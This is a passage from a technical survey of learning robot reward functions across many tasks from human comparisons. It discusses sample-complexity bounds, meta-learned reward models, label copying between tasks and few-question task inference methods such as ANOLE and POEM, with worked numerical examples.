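The *kT* term comes from the quick checks, since fitting *k* weights takes on the order of *k*/ε² examples. The *dk*³ term comes from the roughly *k* tasks that fail the check. Each of these needs on the order of *dk*²/ε² examples, because *L* has *dk* entries to learn and the condition on the sum of the errors multiplies the sample size by another *k*.

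### How closely the theorem fits human comparisons

One version of the theorem covers logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label by applying σ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Learning a reward from comparisons is almost the same problem. If φ(A) lists the features of behaviour A and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (\varphi(A) - \varphi(B))\big),$$

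which is the form used in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). Each comparison is a labelled example. Its input is the difference between the two feature lists, and its label is the person's answer. Setting θ = *Ls* gives every task the same components and its own weights, as the theorem requires.

The theorem's other assumptions suit human comparisons less well. All tasks must draw their inputs from the same distribution, but clips of a kitchen and clips of a road differ in almost every respect. Wang and colleagues expect that this assumption can be relaxed with some care.

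The learner must also know each task's noise level, the error that even a perfect model would make. Otherwise, a failed check could mean either that the shared features are inadequate or that the person answers erratically. In a linear example, Wang and colleagues prove that no test can reliably tell these apart with fewer than on the order of √*d* examples. The algorithm can run with just an upper limit on the noise, but then it guarantees only an error within ε of that limit. Researchers rarely know in advance how consistently someone will judge a new skill, and measuring that consistency also requires labels.

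The logistic version also allows only weak preferences. It limits the length of θ to 1/4 and of the inputs to 1, so no comparison can be more lopsided than about 56 to 44. A model that always predicted 50% would have an excess error below 0.008, so the guarantee is informative only for tolerances smaller than that. People often have much stronger preferences, for example when one of two clips shows a crash.

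Another difficulty is that *L* can be learned efficiently only if the input features vary enough in every direction, but an agent's behaviour determines which features appear in its clips. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards with the same kind of shared structure when the features come from the environment instead of a designer. The weaker coverage of these directions raises the required number of samples by a factor of *d*², which is a million for 1,000 features.

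### A worked example

With 1,000 features and 10 components, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the common factor of 1/ε², the shared method needs 10*T* + 1,000,000 comparisons for *T* tasks. Learning each task separately needs 1,000*T*, because all 1,000 weights must be estimated for every task.

| Tasks | Separate learning | Shared components | Components known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
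| 100 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,010 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Sharing reward components requires as many comparisons as separate learning when there are about 1,010 tasks. It requires ten times as many at 100 tasks and about a ninetieth as many at a million.

These figures illustrate the formulas and don't predict how many labels a real system would need. The formulas are upper bounds, so the true requirements could be much lower. The break-even point is especially sensitive to the number of components, *k*, because it is close to *k*³ whenever *d* is much larger than *k*. It is 126 tasks with five components and about 8,160 with twenty. In Cao, Liu and Vempala's bound for noiseless classification, the shared part grows as *dk*^1.5, which would put the break-even point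 at about 32 tasks for ten components. Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to derive the sharpest possible bound.

The missing constants are also very large. With ten components, 1,000 tasks, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.005, the formula in the proof requires about 11 billion comparisons for each quick check. This is impractical, and Wang and colleagues used far smaller samples in their experiments.

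### The number of retrainings levels off in simulation

Their main simulation has 10 features, 50 tasks and a tolerance of 0.05, with 3, 5 or 8 shared components. At the two lower noise levels, counting the first task, the learner trained its shared features 3 times for three components, an average of 5.1 to 5.3 times for five, and 8 times for eight. The number of trainings was close to the number of components and did not keep rising with the number of tasks.

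With eight components and the highest noise level, the learner trained its features only 5.3 times on average. When answers are very noisy, a missing component makes so little difference to the predictions that most tasks pass the check without it. Similarly, if people judge inconsistently, a reward model could predict their answers about as well as possible and still lack something they care about.

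The simulation tests how often the learner has to retrain, but its sample sizes also allow a rough estimate of the total number of examples needed. For three components, the formulas Wang and colleagues used give about 3,600 examples per check and 68,000 per training, or 381,000 for all 50 tasks. Learning ten separate weights under the same rule takes about 12,000 examples per task, or 599,000 in all, so sharing needs about a third fewer. For eight components, each check takes about 9,600 examples and each training 326,000, which brings the total to about 3.1 million, five times as many as separate learning. Sharing eight components reduces the examples per task only slightly when there are just ten features, and 50 tasks are too few to make up for the examples used in training.

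Retraining levelled off with neural networks too. Over 50 tasks of telling one handwritten digit from five others, the learner trained a network with 128 shared features an average of 4.9 times. On photographs, with a network of more than 11 million parameters, the average was 8. But every check, from the second task to the fiftieth, used at least 1,600 labelled images. The tasks also reused the same ten digits or ten kinds of object, so they probably overlapped more than a household robot's skills would.

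### Why each task still needs labels

The *kT* term remains even when the shared components are known in advance, as in the last column of the worked example, because their weights in a new task are still unknown.

A counting argument shows why clever questions can't remove the need for comparisons on a new task. Suppose the task has ten component weights and each can take any of ten values, which gives ten billion possible rewards. Each comparison has two possible answers, so 33 comparisons can distinguish at most 8.6 billion rewards. The agent therefore needs at least 34 to be sure of identifying the right one, even if it chooses every question perfectly and the person never makes a mistake. Fewer might be enough if earlier tasks also showed which combinations of weights are likely, but the theorem doesn't assume that they do.

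In theories of how agents explore, each task also requires some trials of its own. *Multi-task Representation Learning for Pure Exploration in Linear Bandits* (Du, Huang and Sun, 2023) studies an agent that has to find the best option in each of *M* tasks, such as the best treatment for each of several diseases. If the tasks share *k* components built from the *d* original features, the number of trials falls from order *Md* to order *Mk*, or from *Md*² to *Mk*² when the best option depends on the circumstances. With 1,000 features and 10 components, that is a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold reduction, but the number of trials still grows linearly with the number of tasks.

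Nonlinear features don't change this pattern. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, allow the shared features to be a neural network and bound the reward that an agent loses while it learns. For *M* tasks of *n* steps each, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{Mn\,(Mk + C)},$$

where *C* measures how many different sets of features the agent has to consider. Divided by *M*, this becomes √(*n*(*k* + *C*/*M*)), so the bound on the loss per task levels off at √(*nk*) as tasks are added.

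There is more room to reduce the number of labels needed for the shared part. *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies shared features to human comparisons. It builds on the idea of estimating how relevant each earlier task is to the target task and collecting more data from the relevant ones. This reduces the number of labels needed from earlier tasks, which count toward *S*, but the new task still needs its own weights.

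### Reusing whole strategies

A robot can combine complete ways of performing a task instead of combining rewards. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLAIR, a method for people who want the same task done in different styles. If one table-tennis player demonstrates a topspin strike and another a slice, a third player's push may be a blend of the two.

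FLAIR stores a policy and a reward for each distinct strategy, along with one task reward that all the strategies share. When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR tries many random blends of the stored policies. In each blend, every policy proposes an action and the robot carries out the weighted average. If a blend leads the robot through situations similar enough to those in the demonstration, FLAIR accepts it. If no blend does, FLAIR trains a new policy from scratch and stores it only if it matches the demonstration better than the best blend did.

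Averaging actions carries a risk that adding rewards does not. If one strategy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. FLAIR would reject such a blend if it differed too much from the demonstration, but it would then have to train a new policy.

FLAIR also adjusts its rewards to match the blends. If a strike is 30% topspin, FLAIR trains the topspin reward to make that strike 0.3 times as probable as the demonstration that defined topspin. In a pendulum-balancing task, this adjustment improved the policies' average return by 70%.

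After ten demonstrations, FLAIR had stored an average of 6.3 strategies for the pendulum, 5.3 for a simulated lunar lander and 3.3 for a two-legged walker. After 100 demonstrations in a separate test, it had stored 17, 10 and 6. The number of strategies rose much more slowly than the number of demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues describe as sublinear growth. However, 95 of the 100 demonstrations were random mixtures of five original policies, so five strategies should have been enough. FLAIR stored more than three times that many for the pendulum. The test data made slow growth possible from the start, whereas demonstrations from people might keep introducing new styles.

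Finding a suitable blend took FLAIR 77% fewer practice episodes than training a separate policy to match the demonstration equally well. This reduced computation but not human input, since FLAIR still received one demonstration for every style it had to match, including those it could already produce. Its shared task reward also became slightly less accurate as demonstrations accumulated, which Chen and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

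The researchers also tested FLAIR on a real table-tennis robot. One person demonstrated four basic strikes, and the researchers prepared 20 blends of them. Another 28 people then gave five demonstrations each of their preferred strike, and FLAIR selected the closest blend for each person. Participants gave these blends an average of 96.6 out of 120 for matching their style, compared with 90.0 for policies trained from scratch with the same limited practice. They rated task performance at 66.9 out of 80 for the blends and 56.6 for the policies trained from scratch.

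The 28 participants gave five full demonstrations each, 140 in total, and another 28 would have had to give 140 more. That is a lot of work to convey so little information. A blend of four known strikes has only three free numbers, because the four weights must add up to one, and the robot was choosing among just 20 blends.

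## A meta-learned starting point for robot manipulation rewards

Methods that recombine reward components mostly describe behaviour with features that someone chose in advance. The reward model that Hejna and Sadigh trained for robot arms is instead a neural network that works directly on arm and object positions, and none of its more than 130,000 weights represents a feature such as "broken plate". Labels from earlier tasks can still set the network's starting weights for a new task. Hejna and Sadigh introduced this approach in 2022 and were, to their knowledge, the first to use data from several tasks in reinforcement learning from comparisons. After pretraining on 1.5 million simulated comparisons, they needed one-twentieth as many comparisons for a new task.

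### The method they set out to beat

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) learns each task from scratch. The agent first explores without a task and is rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen, so that the first clips will show varied behaviour. Labelling and training then alternate as usual, but PEBBLE recomputes the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that this experience can still be used to train the policy.

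Some skills need few comparisons this way. Lee and colleagues used 50 to teach a simulated hopper to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. Manipulation took far more. They allowed 2,500 to 50,000 simulated comparisons per task on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles doors, drawers and other objects.

### Training for what happens after the update

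Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that do well on the earlier tasks. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looks for weights that do well after a small update on a few examples of a task. It nests one training step inside another. For reward models, *L* is the comparison loss, ψ stands for the weights, and *D*ᵢ is a batch of comparisons from earlier task *i*. The inner step adapts a copy of the weights to that task:

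$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i).$$

The outer step measures how well the adapted copies do and changes the original weights to improve the result:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i, D_i').$$

α and β are step sizes. Finn and colleagues use new examples, *D*ᵢ′, for the outer step, so a copy can't score well by memorising the comparisons it adapted to. Because ψᵢ depends on ψ, the outer step must compute a gradient through a gradient. This takes more computation but no extra labels for a new task.

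A model with two weights shows the difference from ordinary pretraining. Suppose *x* measures how far open a window ends up, from 0 to 1, and the reward is *uvx*. The earlier tasks include opening windows and closing them. If *u* is 0, the model predicts 50% for every pair, whatever *v* is, and it can't do better on average before it knows which task it faces. Now a person prefers a clip that ends with the window open to one that ends with it shut. A gradient step of size 1 raises *u* by *v*/2:

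- If *v* started at 0.1, *u* becomes 0.05 and the two clips' rewards differ by 0.005. The model still predicts only a 50.1% chance that the person prefers the open window.
- If *v* started at 2, *u* becomes 1 and the rewards differ by 2. The prediction jumps to 88%.

If the person had preferred the shut window, the second model would have moved just as far in the opposite direction. Both models have a loss of 0.69 before the update, so ordinary pretraining doesn't favour either one. After the update, the first model's loss is still 0.69 and the second's is 0.13, so the outer step increases *v*.

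MAML can pretrain a reward model to have the preferences that earlier tasks share. If every earlier task rewards the arm for moving towards the object, the pretrained model will too, before anyone has labelled a clip of the new task.

### The online loop, and why the weights go back

On a new task, Hejna and Sadigh's agent alternates between practising and asking:

1. The policy trains against the current reward model for a fixed number of steps, 5,000 in most of the simulated tests.
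2. Three copies of the reward model predict the answers to many possible comparisons. The agent asks about the pairs on which the copies disagree most, between 8 and 20 at a time in the Meta-World tests. (The first batch is random.)
3. The agent adds the answers to all the earlier answers on this task.
4. It resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again, using the whole collection.
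5. It trains the policy on rewards from the newly adapted model, and the cycle repeats.

The reset in step 4 restores the pretrained weights but keeps all the answers. The pretrained weights can fit a new task in a few steps, and weights already adapted to the first eight answers may have lost that property. Those first answers also come from clumsy early behaviour. They might compare how close the arm gets to a drawer, while later ones compare how far the drawer moves. Starting again lets the model fit both kinds of answer together.

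Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a variant that loaded the pretrained weights once and then trained in the usual way. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the version with resets. In a test with a running robot, the gap was small.

### Twenty times fewer comparisons, by design

The pretraining set covered ten Meta-World tasks, each in 25 variations with different object positions. This made 250 reward functions, and the researchers generated 6,000 comparisons for each. They then tested the reward model on six tasks it had not seen, again with simulated labels.

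| New task | Comparisons with pretraining | Twenty times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| All six | 4,900 | 98,000 |

With the smaller budgets, the agent succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. On every task but Button Press, it ended up as good as an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons, but with twenty times as many, it performed about as well as the pretrained method.

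The factor of twenty comes from budgets that the researchers set in advance, not from the smallest number of labels that would have worked. When they halved the smaller budgets, the final results hardly changed on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into. Label use also varied widely between tasks, with Sweep Into using more than twelve times as many comparisons as Window Close. An agent that moves on to harder skills could therefore need more labels per skill, even with a good starting point.

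The approach also worked outside manipulation. After pretraining on ten running speeds, a simulated cheetah learned to run at an eleventh from about 100 comparisons. PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000.

### Tests with people

A set of 100 comparisons is small enough for a person to supply. One expert user who knew the benchmarks taught four simulated tasks, using 36 comparisons for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for a jointed arm called Reacher, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. The sessions took between 22 minutes and an hour, with two policies per method training in parallel. PEBBLE could not learn Window Close from 64 comparisons, whereas the pretrained model gave the agent a usable reward.

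Many of the pairs looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions, chose half of the Meta-World questions at random, and trained the policy for longer between sessions. Skipped questions still counted towards the budget.

Pretraining also made the questions easier to answer. The starting reward already drew the arm towards objects, so the clips differed in ways a person could see. Late in the Window Close test, the user of the pretrained method chose between a closed window and an open one, while the user of PEBBLE had to compare two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

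Four people, all familiar with robot learning, then taught Reacher with 48 comparisons per policy. The pretrained method outperformed PEBBLE for all four. Its performance fell only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time. This is encouraging, but four specialists are a poor sample of the people who might one day teach a household robot. The Reacher model was also pretrained on 48,000 simulated comparisons, 1,000 times as many as a user gave per policy.

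### The real robot arm

The researchers trained reward models and policies in simulation, then ran the policies on a physical Franka Panda arm. No person labelled these tasks. The agent needed 200 simulated comparisons for each new position the arm had to reach and 2,000 for each new place it had to push a block.

| Goal | Average miss, pretrained | Average miss, PEBBLE | Counts as success within |
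|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first position | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reach, second position | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first position | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second position | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The pretrained method came closer on all four goals, but its average error on each exceeded the researchers' own limit for success. Some of that error comes from the move out of simulation. The new tasks also changed only the positions in a familiar movement, which is a much smaller step than going from drawers to doors.

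### When a good start gets in the way

PEBBLE made real progress in the Door Close test with a human teacher. The robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE's reward model, which was not pretrained, did not discourage this. The pretrained model had learned from earlier tasks to reward grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pretraining that constrains the new reward too much. A homeowner might well prefer the gentler method, but the benchmark measures only whether the door is shut.

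They expect the problem to get worse the more a new task differs from the earlier ones. If the difference is very large, they write, training a reward model from scratch should beat adapting the old one, but they did not test how large it would have to be. All tasks must also share the same state and action spaces, so a reward model for one arm can't transfer directly to a robot with different joints.

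Adapting a reward model can also make it forget the original task. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with robots that could already do a task and used 20 to 400 comparisons to teach them a style, such as walking on a person's right while following them. Adjusting every weight of the reward model often caused this forgetting, and a four-legged robot adapted this way followed the person successfully in only 10% of trials. *FLoRA* instead freezes the old weights and adds a small correction to each layer, built from two thin matrices with few adjustable numbers. With this method, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials.

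Marta and colleagues liken their full fine-tuning baseline to the method of Hejna and Sadigh, but the baseline began from a reward model for one task rather than a MAML starting point. The result therefore shows the risk of adapting many weights to few answers more than it tests meta-learning. This risk matters for a lifelong agent because a person who asks for a new driving style still wants the car to stop at red lights, but may not think to include a red light in any of the comparisons.

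### What the starting point costs

Besides simulated labels, the pretraining relied on scripted policies that could already perform the ten earlier tasks and so produced good clips to compare.

Now suppose that people had labelled those ten tasks, with *N* comparisons each, and that a new task learned from scratch also needs *N*. With pretraining, the factor of twenty applies. Each new task then needs *N*/20, so the total after *T* new tasks is

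$$10N + T\cdot\frac{N}{20} = N\left(10 + \frac{T}{20}\right).$$

Learning the new tasks separately would take *NT* comparisons. Pretraining reduces the total from the eleventh new task onward, and for a large number of tasks it saves close to 95% of the comparisons. The total still grows linearly with the number of new tasks, and with *N* = 10,000 each one needs another 500 comparisons.

The pretraining set was much larger than 10*N*, at 1.5 million comparisons. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) cites this figure as a reason why the method is impractical. At ten seconds per comparison, people would need more than 4,000 hours to label the set. The six new tasks used an average of about 817 comparisons each, compared with 16,333 at PEBBLE's rate, so it would take 97 new tasks for human pretraining on this scale to save more comparisons than it used.

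The formula assumes that the saving stays at a factor of twenty. But a lifelong agent could add each finished task to its pretraining set, and a starting point built from a hundred tasks might be better than one built from ten. If the number of comparisons for the next task were *N*/(2*n*) after *n* earlier tasks, it would also be *N*/20 when *n* is ten. The published result fits both assumptions equally well, yet they lead to very different totals for *N* = 10,000:

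| New tasks | Separate learning | Always *N*/20 per task | *N*/(2*n*) per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 103,600 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 112,200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 600,000 | 123,300 |

To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would have to pretrain on, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 tasks and measure how many adaptation labels the same new tasks need to reach a fixed success rate. In one version of the experiment, they would also have to keep the total number of pretraining labels constant, since more tasks would otherwise also mean more data. If the number of adaptation labels levelled off, each new task would still need some minimum number of labels. If it kept falling, the total number of labels could grow sublinearly with the number of tasks.

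Hejna and Sadigh don't report an experiment that varies the number of earlier tasks. Their appendix varies the number of labels on the new task, how the agent picks its questions, and who answers them, but the Meta-World reward model is always pretrained on ten tasks.

### Later tests and rivals

The MAML method performed poorly throughout the most recent retest, reported in *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They collected 100 human comparisons for each earlier task, usually for three tasks, and gave the method another 100 on the new task. They blame the shortage of pretraining labels, which is plausible because 300 is a five-thousandth of the original 1.5 million. Their paper gives the original number as roughly ten thousand, which doesn't match Hejna and Sadigh's appendix. But the retest also cut the number of earlier tasks from ten to three, so it can't separate the effect of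 fewer tasks from that of fewer labels. It does suggest that the twentyfold saving won't hold when people have to supply a modest pretraining set by hand.

Wang and colleagues instead propose PrefO2O, which uses no human labels on the new task. It learns a compact description of how two clips differ, matches unlabelled pairs from the new task to labelled pairs from earlier ones, and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. It also starts from the earlier reward model. In their tests, it matched or beat PEBBLE-style training that used labels computed from the new task's true reward. When the earlier labels came from a different robot, its success rate dropped by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

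Wang and colleagues also come closest to varying the number of earlier tasks. Three earlier tasks generally gave better results than one, but some single tasks did almost as well and others did clearly worse, which suggests that the choice of task matters as well as the number. The three tasks also came with three times as many labels. Because the new task never received any labels, the comparison can't show how many adaptation labels more earlier tasks would save.

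In PEARL, Liu and colleagues had already copied labels between tasks. They matched whole clips across tasks by how each clip relates to the other clips of its own task. On Meta-World, about 77% of the copied labels were correct. Policies trained on the copied labels with PEARL's noise-tolerant reward model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 92% for policies trained on correct labels.

If copying labels always worked, the number of adaptation labels would be zero and *F*(*T*) would stop growing, apart from checks and relabelling. It can't always work. When a door stands half open, the same unlabelled clips are available whether the person wants it open or shut, so something other than the clips has to settle which one is the task. A benchmark with one goal per scene never puts a method in that position. A household robot would face it daily, and a few answers might be enough to resolve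 it. (The next section covers methods that use such answers to infer which task is meant, instead of tuning the reward model's weights.)

Other researchers have reduced the number of labels without meta-training. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, begin with a rough reward for the new task and use comparisons only to learn a correction to add to it. The rough reward can be as simple as the distance between the robot's hand and the object. When they cut the simulated labels from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while their method stayed at 85% or more with rough rewards written by a person or by a language model. Five volunteers then gave 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster and more reliably than with PEBBLE. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a model that handles both images and text takes over some of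 the labelling of clips, and the robot does at least as well as with PEBBLE, using half as many human labels.

These results weaken the case for using MAML to learn robot rewards. MAML does reduce the feedback needed for each task, but Cao and colleagues need only a tenth of the usual feedback, with one line of code per task and no pretraining labels. That line is also human input, unless a language model writes it, and each new task needs its own. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies MAML's two-step training to reward models for text, treating each language as a task.

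## Identifying a new task from a few answers

Hejna and Sadigh's agent adjusts its whole reward model for every new task. An agent can use far fewer labels if it already has a family of rewards or policies, one for each possible goal, and only has to find out which one the person wants. For example, a robot that can already walk in any direction only has to learn which direction its owner wants.

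Most methods of this kind give the policy an extra input *z*, called the task embedding, which is a short list of numbers that stands for the task. Changing *z* changes what the agent tries to do, so adapting to a new task means finding the right *z*. In ANOLE, for example, *z* consists of just five numbers.

### Inferring a reward from a few demonstrations

The approach has roots in meta-inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations of earlier tasks to infer a new task's reward from only a few new ones. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applied MAML's two-step training to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its method, MandRIL, learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations produce a good reward, without an explicit task embedding. Because the steps are few,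 the result stays close to the starting weights. Xu and colleagues argue that this works roughly like a prior that gives more probability to rewards near the starting point.

MandRIL was tested in simulated houses, where an agent had to find an object or carry it to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, MandRIL received five demonstrations of each new one. In familiar houses, policies based on its rewards succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% when the reward model started from random weights. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks was worse than no pretraining, at 60.8%. Without the five demonstrations, policies based on MandRIL's rewards succeeded only 20.7% of the time, so training on earlier tasks was not enough to identify the new goal. In a separate navigation test, learning from scratch matched MandRIL when there were 20 or more demonstrations.

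*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) made the task variable explicit. In its method, PEMIRL, one network infers the variable from a single demonstration, and a second uses it to compute rewards. The second network could learn one average reward for all tasks, regardless of the variable. To prevent this, training also favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the variable can be recovered. The training demonstrations don't have to be grouped by task.

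Learning a reward worked better than copying movements when the surroundings changed. Yu and colleagues demonstrated a new task in a maze and then moved the barrier, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. Policies that imitated the demonstration scored about −29. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. Training the new policy required more practice in the changed maze but no further demonstrations.

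One demonstration can be enough to identify a new task because it contains many decisions. A comparison contains only one, so an agent that learns from comparisons has to choose its questions carefully.

### ANOLE and the problem of wrong answers

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a Rényi-Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which some answers may be wrong. During meta-training, the paper's algorithm, ANOLE, learns a policy that depends on *z* and a preference predictor that estimates which of two clips a person with the goal represented by *z* would choose. For a new task, ANOLE draws candidate values of *z* from the range covered by the training tasks, then asks the person to compare clips.

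Each answer agrees with the predictions of some candidates and contradicts those of others. An agent that discards every contradicted candidate can halve the pool with a well-chosen question. This is safe only if people never make mistakes, because a single wrong answer removes the right candidate for good. When 20% of answers are wrong, ten answers include at least one mistake 89% of the time.

ANOLE therefore keeps contradicted candidates and counts their contradictions. In the experiments it asks ten questions and allows for two wrong answers. To choose a question, it needs to know how much each candidate is still in play, and it measures this with a quantity called Berlekamp's volume. For a candidate with *m* contradictions, when *n* questions remain and the limit is *e* wrong answers, the volume is

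$$V = \sum_{\ell=0}^{e-m} \binom{n}{\ell}.$$

A candidate's volume is the number of ways the remaining answers could contradict it without taking it over the limit on mistakes. At the start, with ten questions left and two mistakes allowed, every candidate has a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After the first answer, a candidate that agreed with it has a volume of 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that didn't has 1 + 9 = 10.

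Those two numbers add up to 56. A question always divides the pool's total volume between its two possible answers. The best question divides it equally, because the total then halves whichever answer the person gives. ANOLE samples 100 pairs of clips and shows the person the pair that divides the volume most equally. After the tenth answer, it selects the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

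Allowing for mistakes reduces how many candidates the agent can consider. Ten perfect halvings shrink the total volume by a factor of 1,024. If no mistakes are allowed, each candidate starts with a volume of 1, so the pool can hold 1,024 of them. If two mistakes are allowed, each starts with a volume of 56, so the pool can hold only 18. That may still be enough for a simple task. Eighteen walking directions spread evenly around a circle are 20 degrees apart, so one of them is always within 10 degrees of the direction the person wants.

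### How well ten comparisons worked

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six benchmarks in which simulated robots must run forwards or backwards, reach a given speed, head in a given direction or go to a given place. With ten comparisons and 20% wrong answers, ANOLE clearly outperformed both random questions and a strategy that discarded any candidate that an answer contradicted. Random questions worked better than neural networks trained to compute *z* directly from the answers.

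With no wrong answers, the discarding strategy did as well as ANOLE. As the error rate rose to 30%, both did worse, but ANOLE's performance fell much less. ANOLE allows for at most two wrong answers out of ten, and at an error rate of 20%, more than two are wrong about 32% of the time.

The researchers also collected 200 human answers for each of three benchmarks. Only 6.2% were wrong, and the robots did better than with simulated answers, 20% of which were wrong. However, the task was unusually easy to judge, because the participant was given a goal direction and saw each clip as a path on a flat map. On two of the three benchmarks, the only possible goals were running forwards and running backwards. One reliable answer is enough to identify the goal, and five are enough even if up to two are wrong. Someone judging videos of a robot folding laundry would probably make more mistakes and have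 more goals to tell apart.

ANOLE's meta-training relied on known reward functions. In an additional test, Ren and colleagues instead trained the policy on a reward learned from comparisons, again supplied by the simulator. ANOLE still outperformed the networks that computed *z* directly.

The candidates also come only from the range of training tasks. Suppose a robot has learned to walk in every direction, and its owner wants it to stand still. The robot will ask its ten questions and choose a direction anyway. If every candidate contradicts three or more answers, either the person has made more mistakes than expected or the right goal isn't among the candidates. ANOLE doesn't distinguish between these cases and picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers.

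### POEM turns preferences into distances

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, found a more direct link between answers and tasks. Their method, POEM, arranges the embeddings so that similar tasks are those whose best behaviours a person would accept most readily in place of each other. If *S* measures the similarity of two embeddings, then for any tasks *A*, *B* and *C*,

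$$S(z_A, z_B) \ge S(z_A, z_C) \iff \text{for task } A,\ \text{the best policy for } B \succ \text{the best policy for } C.$$

Suppose the tasks are running speeds between 0 and 4 metres per second, and a person wants 2.6. The agent shows a run at 1 and a run at 3. The person prefers 3, so the wanted speed is closer to 3 than to 1 and must be above 2. Next the agent shows 2.5 and 3.5. The person prefers 2.5, so the speed must be below 3. Finally, the person prefers 2.75 to 2.25, which leaves speeds between 2.5 and 3, so each answer has halved the range.

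Speeds lie on a line, but most tasks have no such obvious order. Xu and Zhu prove that an embedding with the required property exists, and they train a network to find one by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to similarities instead of rewards. The embeddings must also let other parts of the system recover each task's true reward and a good policy. On a new task, POEM picks the two candidates whose comparison would leave the smallest pool in the worst case.

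Xu and Zhu also prove how strongly the remaining candidates concentrate on the right embedding, *z*\*. If *p*₀ is the probability density at *z*\* before any questions and *p*ₖ the density after *k* answers, then

$$p_k(z^*) \ge \frac{p_0(z^*)}{C_1\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}.$$

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants, and ε limits the error in the person's answers. With no error, the second term in the denominator is zero, the first term halves with every answer, and the candidates converge on *z*\*. If there is any error, the second term stays the same however many questions the agent asks, so the guarantee eventually stops improving. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the logarithm from 0.20 to 0.85, which makes the final guarantee about four times weaker. The proof also assumes that the embedding has exactly the required property and that the policy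 for each embedding is optimal, but trained networks only approximate both conditions.

In tests, POEM used up to ten comparisons to adapt to new running speeds for a simulated cheetah and ant, new directions for a humanoid, and new manipulation tasks from Meta-World. Xu and Zhu report a substantial improvement over earlier methods. Hejna and Sadigh allowed 200 to 2,500 comparisons for each new Meta-World task, but their agent had to learn the skill as well as the goal, whereas POEM had already learned a family of policies from the true rewards of its training tasks.

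Related methods change what the person compares or how the agent uses the answers. In *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026), an expert states which of two known tasks is closer to the new one, without looking at any behaviour. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) feeds the preferences into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which adapts without changing its weights. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) treats each user's preferred balance between cost and quality as a task. It collects their answers before regular use begins, because constant questions would annoy them.

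Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, identify an unseen reward within a few episodes by steering the agent towards informative situations and learning from the numerical rewards it collects there. If the environment doesn't provide these rewards, a person would have to.

### Telling 1,024 tasks apart

Suppose a new task is equally likely to be any of 1,024 possibilities. The agent needs at least ten error-free yes-or-no answers to identify it, by the same counting argument as for component weights, because it takes ten answers to form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. Ten are enough if the agent can always find a question that splits the remaining tasks in half.

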